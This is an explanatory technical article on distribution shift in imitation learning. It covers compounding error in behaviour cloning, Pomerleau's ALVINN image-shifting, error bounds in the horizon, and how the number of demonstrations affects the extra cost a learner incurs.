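# Distribution shift in imitation learning: the states an expert visits and the states its imitator visits

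## Why does an imitator meet states its expert never showed it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. Engineers use it to train robot arms, vehicles and simulated characters, largely because people can often demonstrate a skill they could not write down as rules. Its well-known weakness is that the examples come from situations the expert got into, while the trained system acts in situations its own actions bring about, and the two may differ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts this mismatch among the main obstacles to trusting systems that learn by copying.

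### The basic terms

To teach a car to steer, someone drives it well for an afternoon while a computer records the camera image and the steering wheel's angle several times a second.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the next action, such as the car's position and heading, its speed, the bend ahead, and the truck in front. A camera image shows only part of the state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the two as the same for simplicity and warns that performance may suffer when the view leaves something out. This simplification does little harm for steering along an empty road.

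A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The human driver follows the expert policy, which we can learn about only by watching what the driver does. The network being trained, called the learner, has its own policy. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one drive, from start to end. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one drive. At ten steering decisions a second, a five-minute drive has a horizon of 3,000.

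A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Nearly all of a careful driver's states are views from the middle of the lane, while a larger share of a careless driver's are views from the verge. The road is the same in both cases, so the state distribution depends on the driver as well as the road.

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to learn from the recordings. It splits the trajectories into separate state-action pairs and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning, with no further driving. For a steering angle, the usual penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles. For a choice among a few fixed actions, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's choice. As Santana notes, the standard calculation treats the pairs as independent and so ignores their order.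 That makes training easy, but the penalty for a wrong angle depends only on the error in that frame and doesn't account for where the angle would have taken the car.

### From a small error to an unfamiliar view

Now the trained network steers the car. On a straight stretch, it outputs a steering angle slightly too far to the left. The car drifts, and a moment later it is thirty centimeters from where the driver would have been. The next camera image therefore shows the road from a position the driver never occupied, with the left edge too near and the lane markings at the wrong slant.

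The network still has to output an angle. Training pushed its outputs toward the right answer for views from the middle of the lane but barely constrained its output for this view, so the angle is in effect a guess that depends on how the fitted function extends beyond its data. The guess may be good, since networks do generalize, and the car then steers back toward the middle. If it is bad, the car moves farther out, the next image resembles the recordings even less, and another wrong angle becomes more likely. This growth of error over an episode, where one mistake leads to states in which further mistakes are more likely, is called *compounding error*.

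A small deviation is enough to start the process. Santana lists several causes: a network too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, a finite set of recordings, noisy sensors, delays between command and movement, and an environment where the same action does not always have the same result. The demonstrations may also have faults, such as a driver overshooting turns.

The camera shows the drift as soon as it happens, but the imitator may not have learned how to correct it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which discusses robots that handle objects, notes that fresh observations help a robot respond to deviations but do not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

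The same loop can occur while the car stays in its lane. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) considers a policy that receives its own previous action as an input, which designers often want because it keeps the control smooth. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so repeating the last action fits almost every frame. Once the policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and makes it more likely to keep braking. A car that brakes on a clear road for no reason is in a state that a good driver's recordings do not contain, even though the view through the windshield is ordinary.

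### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The difficulty was already plain in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a version that took as input a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder and one signal about the brightness of the road. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, and 45 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

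Pomerleau trained this first network on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a human's driving. He made the images by randomly varying the settings of a road simulator. The target for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road some distance ahead. After 40 passes through the images, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time on new artificial roads. It also drove the real van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

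One of the simulator's nearly 200 settings was the vehicle's position relative to the road center, so the training included off-center views from the beginning, each with the correct way back as its target. But generating the artificial roads took about six hours of computing, and when they curved less than the real road, the network could not handle a sharp bend. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) replaced the simulated examples with examples from a human driver. The network learned in under five minutes while a person drove the van. Its input was the current camera image, and its target was the driver's current steering direction.

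Pomerleau observed that a network trained on a person's driving would never face a situation in which it had to recover from being out of line, because the person steers down the middle of the road. Yet the network would need to recover as soon as it drove for itself. Pomerleau had already warned in his 1989 report that accurate driving was not enough as training material and that the network also needed examples of returning to the road center after a mistake. The demonstrator's skill therefore works against the network, because a precise driver leaves almost no record of the corrections that a clumsier driver would have made.

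Pomerleau edited the camera images instead of asking the driver to swerve on purpose. For each image, software produced 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, so the most extreme copies showed the road as if the van were 1.75 meters from its true position. The software moved the pixels at the bottom of the image, which show nearby ground, more than those at the top to keep the perspective right.

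Each copy also needed a new steering target, because the driver's angle would have been wrong from the shifted position. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains the rule for a closely related version, which used random shifts of up to 1.25 meters and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The correct direction was the one that would bring the van to the point the driver had been steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. If a copy placed the van a meter too far left, its target pointed farther to the right.

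The original image and its 14 copies then replaced 15 older examples in a running set of 200, and the network made one training pass over the whole set before the next image arrived. About 50 such rounds were enough. The running set also helped keep the network from forgetting how to take curves on a long straight stretch, as it would have if it had trained only on the latest images. Networks trained this way reached the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour and drove for up to half a mile on several kinds of road, until they came to the end of the road or a difficult intersection. Pomerleau's later *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* reports a top speed of 55 miles per hour.

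Neither of the two papers on the image-shifting method reports how a network performed without the shifted copies, so it is unclear how much they helped. There is good reason to expect a benefit, though, because Pomerleau could use simple geometry to work out both what the camera would show from a position the van had not been in and approximately what the driver would have done there. Few tasks allow both calculations; shifting a photograph of an empty street, for example, can't show how a driver would respond to a pedestrian who steps off the curb. The method also covered only the range of positions that Pomerleau chose in advance, so a van that strayed well beyond that range would again have been outside the data.

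### Shifts from outside and shifts from within

One of ALVINN's failures had a different cause. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined its internal features and found that it had learned to detect the road itself only weakly and relied mostly on the ditch, which was now on the left.

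A human driver on the return trip would also have had the ditch on the left, so this is *environment shift*, a change in the surroundings that would also alter what the expert encounters. New lighting, snow, and different objects on a table are other examples. In *learner-induced shift*, the surroundings stay as they were during the demonstrations, and the learner's own actions make its state distribution differ from the expert's. Recording the expert again under the present conditions can distinguish the two. If the new recordings look like the old ones and only the learner ends up in different states, the learner's actions are responsible. Both shifts can occur together. An unfamiliar ditch may cause the first wrong steering angle, which then leads to more unfamiliar views.

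Environment shift is often a case of what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the inputs at test time follow a different distribution from the training inputs, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a program that recognizes traffic signs might be trained on summer photographs and used in winter. The program's outputs don't affect whether it snows, so an engineer can photograph snow-covered signs before training begins and give more weight to the training images that most resemble them.

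Learner-induced shift satisfies the same definition, and much of the literature uses the same name for it. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) applies "covariate shift" to the gap between the observations in the demonstrations and those that arise when the learned policy runs, while Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write of policy-induced distribution shift. Learner-induced shift differs in practice, however, because the strong methods for correcting covariate shift require samples of the test inputs, and in imitation learning those inputs result from the decisions of the policy being trained. Spencer and colleagues, who point this out, call it a chicken-or-egg problem, since no one can collect the learner's states before there is a learner. Training a first policy and recording the states it visits doesn't solve the problem, because retraining on those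 records produces a second policy, which visits different states.

### Two averages

The notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, makes the difference exact. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, $\pi$ for a candidate policy and $\Pi$ for the class of policies that the training procedure can choose from. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ if $\pi$ has made all the decisions before that step. The average over the episode,

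$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t,$$

is the state distribution of $\pi$. Finally, let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the penalty for disagreeing with the expert in state $s$; in the simplest case it is 1 for a different action and 0 for the same one. Behavior cloning looks for the policy with the smallest average penalty over the expert's states:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{BC}} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

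What matters on the road is the average penalty over the learner's states:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

The formulas differ by one asterisk. In the first, the states come from the fixed recordings. In the second, the candidate policy appears twice, so changing it alters both the errors in each state and how often each state counts. Ross and colleagues note that this makes the second problem hard to optimize even when the penalty in each state is mathematically well behaved. They also note that nobody can calculate $d_\pi$, because the workings of the environment are unknown and complex, so the only way to sample from it is to let the policy act.

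With the simple 0-or-1 penalty, the first average is the *error rate*, ε. The second average can be very different, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network picks a wrong angle in 1% of views from the middle of the lane and in 50% of views from the edge. The driver was at the edge in only one frame out of a thousand, so the mistakes there barely affect the error rate over the expert's states, which is about 1.05%. Now suppose the network spends a fifth of its time at the edge when it drives. Its error rate over its own states is then 10.8%. On a drive of 3,000 decisions, it would pick 324 wrong angles, compared with the roughly 31 we would expect from the error rate on the recordings.

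Gao and colleagues also conclude that, for present-day robots, a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will encounter. One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert label the states it reaches. This brings training closer to the states the learner visits, but takes more of the expert's time. The need for such a remedy grows with the time the learner must act without help, since in the worst case, as Ross and colleagues recount, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

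## How fast can small errors grow?

The square of the horizon comes from a theorem about cost. Suppose that every decision in an episode carries a cost between 0 and 1. For the car, this might be 1 for each tenth of a second outside the lane and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost we expect over an episode in which the policy $\pi$ makes all T decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if a learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states, then

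$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

An error rate of 0.1% over 100 decisions therefore allows an extra cost of up to 10, out of a possible 100. Over 200 decisions, the same error rate allows up to 40. The inequality holds for any costs between 0 and 1, so we can use it without knowing the true costs of the task, which Ross and colleagues note we may never observe in imitation learning.

### Where the two factors of T come from

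We can compare the expert and the learner by having each drive the same episode in its own car, with the same gusts of wind and the same traffic. We assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state. As long as the learner chooses that action too, both cars stay in the same state.

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state the expert has reached at step t. The average of these probabilities over the episode is ε, so their sum is Tε. The learner's first disagreement can only happen in a state that the expert has also reached, because until then the two cars were together. The probability that it happens at step t is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that we assume the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing. There are $T-t+1$ such steps, counting the step of the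 mistake itself, so

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T\cdot T\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the learner could make its first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that mistake may affect. The proof uses no information about how the learner behaves after it leaves the expert's states, because the error rate provides none.

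The sum in the middle expression also depends on when the errors occur. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or roughly half of $T^2\varepsilon$. It gets close to $T^2\varepsilon$ only if the errors fall at the very beginning of the episode, when they can affect the most remaining steps.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives a small example of this with three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. The expert moves from the start to the good state and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 at each step, which is the same as avoiding a cost of 1. The cloned policy is perfect in the good state, but at the start it picks the wrong action with probability Tε and lands in the bad state, where it picks the wrong action every time and never gets out.

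The expert visits the start only once in T decisions, so a mistake made there with probability Tε adds just ε to the average error rate. The learner's behavior in the bad state does not affect this rate, because the expert never enters that state. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes a mistake at the start in 10% of episodes and then incurs a loss of 1 on each of the remaining 99 steps. Its average loss per episode is 9.9, and the bound is 10.

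For tasks with no fixed end, theorists usually give later steps less weight, multiplying by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step into the future. The effective horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) extends the result to this setting and gives an example in which growth with the square of the effective horizon is again unavoidable, up to a constant factor.

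### A predictor that falls out of step

The cloned policy in Janson's task does badly in the bad state because it never learned what to do there. Errors can also pile up when the learner is just as reliable after a mistake as before it. An example due to Matti Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues summarize in a footnote, concerns a program that predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. During training the program receives the correct previous item. At test time it receives its own last output. If its error rate in training is ε, the expected number of mistakes over a test sequence of length T can be

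$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

A march is one process that produces this formula. The correct sequence is left, right, left, right. The program names the opposite foot to the one it has just received, except that with probability ε it slips and repeats the same foot. With correct inputs, a slip causes only one mistake, because the next input is still correct. When the program runs on its own outputs, a slip puts it out of step. It keeps alternating, but every foot it names is wrong until a second slip puts it back in step.

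Let $q_t$ be the probability that the program is out of step at position t. It can be out of step either because it already was and did not slip, or because it was in step and did:

$$q_t=(1-\varepsilon)\,q_{t-1}+\varepsilon\,(1-q_{t-1}),\qquad q_0=0,$$

and the solution is $q_t=\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$. Adding this up over all T positions gives the formula above. For ε = 0.01 the numbers are as follows.

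| Length of the sequence | Mistakes with correct inputs | Mistakes with its own outputs | Largest number the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 1,000 |

At T = 100, the same program with the same 1% error rate averages one mistake in one setting and nearly 29 in the other. The bound of 100 is more than three times the second figure, partly because slips occur throughout the sequence instead of at its start and partly because a second slip cancels the first. The growth is quadratic only while a slip is unlikely over the whole sequence, and it slows as the sequence gets longer. Going from 10 items to 100 multiplies the mistakes by about 55, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by only about 17, because the share of time the program is out of step levels off at one half. (In the last row, T²ε would be 10,000, although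 1,000 predictions can contain at most 1,000 mistakes.)

### The price of a single slip

For the car, a slip is usually less serious, because a competent driver who took the wheel afterwards would soon have the car back in the middle of the lane. The *recovery cost*, u, expresses this as a number. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and drives to the end. Ross and colleagues use it in a companion to the first bound:

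$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_\pi .$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the learner's error rate on the states it visits. Papers usually write the extra cost as uTε, so it is easy to miss that this ε differs from the one in T²ε.

The proof goes from the learner to the expert one decision at a time. Take an episode in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. With t = T, this is an ordinary episode of the learner. With t = 0, it is an ordinary episode of the expert. Now compare the episode in which the learner hands over after step t with the one in which it hands over after step t − 1. Up to step t they are identical, and the learner has produced the state in which they part. At step t the learner decides in one and the expert in the other, and from then on the expert decides in both. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the cost from that point to the end if someone takes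 action a in state s and the expert then carries on. Adding up the differences gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))\big].$$

Each bracket is zero where the learner and the expert agree, and at most $u$ where they disagree. The expected number of disagreements is $T\varepsilon_\pi$, so the sum is at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$.

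Janson proves the T²ε bound with the same argument in reverse, letting the expert make the early decisions and the learner the late ones. The sum is then over states the expert visits, so the ordinary error rate is enough. But the loss from a wrong action now depends on how the learner would continue from there, and without knowing that, we have to allow for a loss of up to T. Recordings of the expert are enough to estimate the error rate in this proof, but estimating the one in the uTε bound requires the expert's answers in states the learner has reached.

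The five-minute drive described earlier involves 3,000 decisions. If a good driver needs about a second to correct any wrong steering angle, a mistake leads to at most ten decisions' worth of bad position, so u is 10. A learner that errs in 0.1% of its own states then adds at most 10 × 3,000 × 0.001 = 30 to the total cost, which is equivalent to three seconds of bad driving. Recovery isn't always possible. If a robot arm carrying a glass across a kitchen in 300 decisions opens its gripper at the wrong moment, the glass breaks, and even an expert can't recover. If each decision after the breakage adds 1 to the total cost, u is 300, and the same error rate allows an increase of up to 90 out of a possible 300.

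The recovery cost u depends on both the task and the expert, and it must be large enough to cover the worst action in any state the learner may reach. A mountain road with one unguarded bend therefore has a recovery cost close to T, even if the rest of the road is harmless. Ross and colleagues note that u stays constant as episodes get longer if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. If the cost we measure is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1.

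How fast errors appear to grow also depends on how we penalize the broken glass. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, with a single penalty of 1 at the end for failure. The bound drops from T²ε to Tε because a failure is counted once instead of at every later step. For the glass, Tε gives a failure rate of at most 30%, which is the earlier result in different units, since 90 out of 300 is also 30%. It is more informative to compare the share of the episode that a learner can lose, which grows in proportion to the horizon when mistakes are permanent but does not grow when the expert can undo them for a fixed penalty.

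The two earlier examples fall on different sides of this line. In the marching program, the expert is the rule "name the other foot", and following it perfectly after a slip keeps the program out of step to the end. Its recovery cost is therefore T, although it errs no more often on its own outputs than on correct inputs. For Janson's task, we add the assumption that the right action in the bad state leads straight back to the good one. A slip then costs only 1 if the expert takes over, but the learner has not learned this action. In the 10% of episodes where it goes wrong at the start, it goes wrong on all 100 decisions, so its error rate is 0.1% on the expert's states and 10% on its own. The companion bound gives 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, the same as T²ε. Teaching the learner the expert's action in the bad state would remove nearly all of the loss, but similar teaching would not help the marching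 program.

This difference bears on whether behavior cloning is to blame for the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) addresses that question by fixing the number of demonstrations, N, instead of the error rate. With |S| possible states, behavior cloning can reduce the error rate to about |S|/N, so the T²ε bound gives an extra cost of about |S|T²/N. The paper constructs tasks in which no method that learns from the demonstrations alone can improve on this scaling. Doubling the length of such a task requires about four times as many demonstrations to keep the extra cost the same. Even methods that let the learner query the expert during training, such as DAgger, cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case. This fits the companion bound, since correcting the learner on its own states helps little if u is as large as T.

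### Three regimes

Real tasks are rarely that bad, and Spencer and colleagues sort them into three regimes by what makes them hard. The classification assumes an unlimited supply of demonstrations, so recording more would not remove any of the remaining error.

In the regime called easy, the expert is *realizable*, meaning that the class of policies Π available to training includes the expert's own. With enough data, training can then drive the error rate to zero, and the general bound, which is T² times the error rate, falls to zero with it. This regime requires a sufficiently flexible network, inputs that contain what the expert used to decide, and a lot of recordings. With a finite number of recordings, some error will remain, and the general bound still applies to it.

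The other two regimes are for *misspecified* learners, meaning that no policy in Π matches the expert everywhere. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes this as common in practice, because a robot often cannot see what the human demonstrator saw or move the way the human moved. Such a learner will inevitably make some errors, and their effect depends on which states they lead to.

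Spencer and colleagues measure this with the *density ratio*, C, the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. In the earlier lane example, the driver spent 0.1% of the time at the edge and the network 20%, so C is 200. If C is finite, we can express an average over the learner's states as a weighted average over the expert's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[A(s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}^t}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi^t(s)}{d_{\pi^*}^t(s)}\,A(s)\right]\le C\,u\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

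where A(s) is the extra cost of the learner's action in state s if the expert takes over afterwards, the same difference of Q values as in the last proof. The weight is at most C, and A(s) is at most u and is zero wherever the two agree. Summing over the episode gives an extra cost of at most TCuε. The T²ε bound also still holds, so we may use whichever is smaller:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min\big(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon\big).$$

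The new term helps when Cu is smaller than T. On the drive with 3,000 decisions and a recovery cost of 10, a density ratio of 200 makes Cu equal to 2,000, so the gain is modest. If the driver had been less precise and spent 2% of the time at the edge, C would be 10 and the limit would be one-thirtieth of T²ε. This difference quantifies Pomerleau's complaint that recordings of a skilled driver contain too few corrections.

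This is the "Goldilocks" regime, which requires that the expert have at least a small probability of visiting every state the learner will visit. C can be finite even when the data include very few visits to some of these states. In the example, a five-minute recording would contain about three views from the edge. Spencer and colleagues show that using a simulator with the original recordings can remove the factor C without querying the expert again. They speculate that many real applications belong in this regime, but they do not measure C for any of them.

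In the hard regime, a misspecified learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The density ratio is then infinite, so only the T²ε bound remains, and reweighting the recordings can't help because they contain no examples of those states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner needs repeated access to the expert. This is consistent with the finding that querying the expert brings no gain in the worst case, because they usually count disagreement with the expert as the cost, which sets u to 1. In a task where a mistake can't be undone, the expert's answers come too late to help.

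Their paper states the T²ε bound with the error rate defined on the learner's states, but the theorem they cite, from the 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues, defines it on the expert's states. The bound with the learner's error rate is true, because u can never exceed T, but it does not apply to behavior cloning, which controls the error only on the expert's states.

### What the worst case leaves open

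The T²ε bound covers every task with the same horizon and error rate, including contrived ones like the three-state example. It is also too high to be useful at many practical error rates. An episode's total cost can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, which is one wrong decision in 3,000 on the five-minute drive. ALVINN's first network missed roughly 10% of the time. If we treat that as its error rate, the bound is uninformative for any drive longer than ten decisions, but the network drove the van for 400 meters.

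The density ratio has a similar weakness, since it applies the worst factor to every error. In the invented lane example, errors at the edge account for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.05% total error rate. Multiplied by 200, they become 10 percentage points. Errors from the middle of the lane shrink slightly because the network spends less time there than the driver did, so the total is the 10.8% we found before. The bound multiplies the whole 1.05% by 200 and gives 210%, which is impossible for an error rate. Two policies with the same ε and C can therefore perform very differently, depending on whether their errors fall in states they visit more often than the expert does.

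Plain behavior cloning often performs much better in experiments than the theory guarantees. Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert trajectories in each of seven standard simulated control tasks and averaged the results over seven random seeds. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the clone scored 500 points, the same as its expert. In HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487, and in Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, 3,258 against 3,554. The largest gap was in Ant, a four-legged walker, with 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely. Where other researchers had reported weak results from cloning, Spencer and colleagues got reasonable ones with stronger optimization and a different class of model.

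They do not take this as proof that compounding error is rare. They think these benchmarks all lie in the easy regime and are therefore a poor test of driving on a road, where several groups have reported cars that start to brake and then keep braking. The bound is also not always conservative, although it seems to be. It counts exact disagreements, and a steering angle predicted as a decimal number almost never matches the driver's exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous. Analyses based on the logarithmic penalty, however, find conditions under which the loss does not grow with the horizon.

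The worst case therefore doesn't determine how much a given error rate will hurt the performance of a particular robot or car, or whether longer episodes will make the problem worse. That depends on which errors the learner makes, where they lead and how hard they are to undo. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* argues that a misspecified learner can find out which mistakes are the harmful ones only by interacting with the environment.

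## Can better training on the same demonstrations avoid the growth?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, but someone training a policy can choose only how many demonstrations to record and how to fit the policy to them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations, N. They found that behavior cloning can avoid one of the two factors of T if the expert is realizable and deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state), a single network makes the decisions at every step, and training uses the logarithmic penalty.

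In Janson's three-state task, the cloned policy picks the wrong action at the start in 10% of episodes. But the expert always makes the same move there, so a single recording shows the right action, and a policy that copied it would never enter the bad state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* makes the same point about Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth, where behavior cloning performs as well as the expert after one demonstration. Such examples prove that a policy with error rate ε can lose as much as T²ε, but not that training on N recordings would produce that policy.

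### Counting spoiled episodes

The usual way to bound the cost in terms of the number of recordings has two steps. Let L be the natural logarithm of the number of policies in Π, and R the most that one episode can cost. (A neural network has infinitely many settings, so theorists replace L with a similar measure of the size of the class.) First, N recordings bring the error rate down to about L/N. Longer recordings don't lower it further in general, because the decisions within one recording are related and may all show the same situation. Second, as in the proof of the T²ε bound, we multiply the error rate by T and by R. If each decision can cost up to 1, R equals T and the result is T²L/N.

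Both steps can be tight, but for different learners. The error rate can be as high as L/N if a learner disagrees with the expert throughout a few episodes. The extra factor of T is needed only if the learner disagrees just once per episode, so that the same number of wrong decisions spoils T times as many episodes. Recordings would soon reveal such a learner, because so many of them would contain a mismatch.

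Foster and colleagues therefore count episodes instead of decisions. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Both incur the same cost in episodes without a disagreement, so the learner's extra cost is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two cars stay together until the first disagreement. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate ρ, even though the learner and the expert may visit different states.

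The simplest case is a class of deterministic policies, from which we choose one that matches every recorded decision. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ρ of episodes matches all N recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\rho N}$. The probability that any policy this bad passes the test is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\rho N}$. If we accept a risk δ of that happening, then

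$$\rho\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\qquad J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon now matters only through R. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and a risk of 1%, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of episodes. On the drive with 3,000 decisions, that limits the extra cost to about 55. Putting the same 1.8% into T²ε gives more than 165,000.

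### Fitting whole episodes

Real training rarely matches every recorded decision. Foster and colleagues show that if training counts wrong decisions and ends slightly short of the best possible average, the extra cost can again be as large as R times T times the shortfall. The logarithmic penalty is more robust. Over one recording it adds up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

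and the product is the probability that the policy would choose the whole recorded sequence of actions in the recorded states. Minimizing this penalty is thus the same as fitting the distribution of whole episodes by maximum likelihood.

The proof measures the quality of the fit with the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ. It is 0 if the learner and the expert produce the same trajectories equally often and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood limit D² to about 2L/N, and for a deterministic expert the extra cost is at most 4RD². A shortfall in training now adds only R times its size, up to a constant, with no further factor of T. However, this shortfall is a sum over the episode. If each decision contributes the same small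 amount, the sum still grows with T.

The table gives the resulting limits on the extra cost, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. L₁ is the value of L for the policies available at a single step.

| | Deterministic expert, one set of parameters for all steps | Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | Random expert, one set of parameters, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
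| Sparse rewards: R stays fixed as episodes get longer | RL/N | RTL₁/N | R√(L/N) |
| Dense rewards: each decision can cost up to 1, so R = T | TL/N | T²L₁/N | T√(L/N) |

With dense rewards, a deterministic expert and shared parameters, doubling the episode length T doubles the reward the learner loses relative to the expert. The learner therefore loses the same fraction of the reward whatever the episode length, but keeping the total lost reward below a fixed amount takes a number of demonstrations proportional to T.

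For an expert that acts partly at random, it can take a number proportional to T². The full result for such experts is

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2L}{N}}+\frac{RL\log N}{N},$$

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the cost. A driver who sometimes overtakes now and sometimes a second later, with the same outcome, adds nothing to σ². If no single action can change the remaining cost by more than a fixed amount in either direction, σ² grows only in proportion to T, and so does the number of recordings needed.

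### A separate table for every step

These results are compatible with the proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that on some tasks no method can beat |S|T²/N. That proof covers a different learning problem, in which a policy is a set of tables, one for each time step, and the expert may act differently in the same state at different times. Seeing how the driver steers from the left edge of the lane at decision 1,200 then teaches the learner nothing about how the driver steers from there at decision 1,201.

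If |A| is the number of actions, a single table for all steps gives L = |S| log |A|. With T separate tables, L is T times as large. The dense rate TL/N then grows as T² again, so the second factor of T comes from the number of separate tables to learn. This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, whose proof relies on states that appear in no recording at a given step. In those states, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in the constructed task a wrong guess worsens performance for the rest of the episode.

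Knowing where actions lead helps even with separate tables. The same paper gives a method called MIMIC-MD that uses the environment's exact transition probabilities. It splits the recordings into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In other states, it chooses actions so that its trajectories match, as closely as possible, the trajectories in the second half that visit at least one state missing from the first. For a deterministic expert, this lowers the limit to |S|T^{3/2}/N, which is 10 times smaller when T is 100, ignoring constants. No method given these probabilities can do better than |S|T/N in the worst case.

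### What interaction can still add

Cloning already achieves TL/N, and Foster and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the policy class, a learner gains nothing in the worst case by querying the expert. For any N and T, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method, interactive or not, has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times T/N. This is true even though the recovery cost u is only 1.

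Suppose, for example, that one drive in N is foggy from start to finish, and the two candidate policies differ only in how they steer in fog. About 37% of the time, N drives include no fog, whether the expert or the learner is driving, so the learner never gets to ask the expert how to steer in it. If the learner then guesses wrong, it incurs a loss of 1 for every decision on a foggy drive, which averages T/N per drive.

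Interaction can still help in particular cases. When each step has its own parameters, Foster and colleagues derive a limit of about uTL₁/N for DAgger, which is much lower than cloning's T²L₁/N if mistakes are easy to undo. When the steps share parameters, DAgger's limit is uTL/N, which improves on cloning only if u is well below 1.

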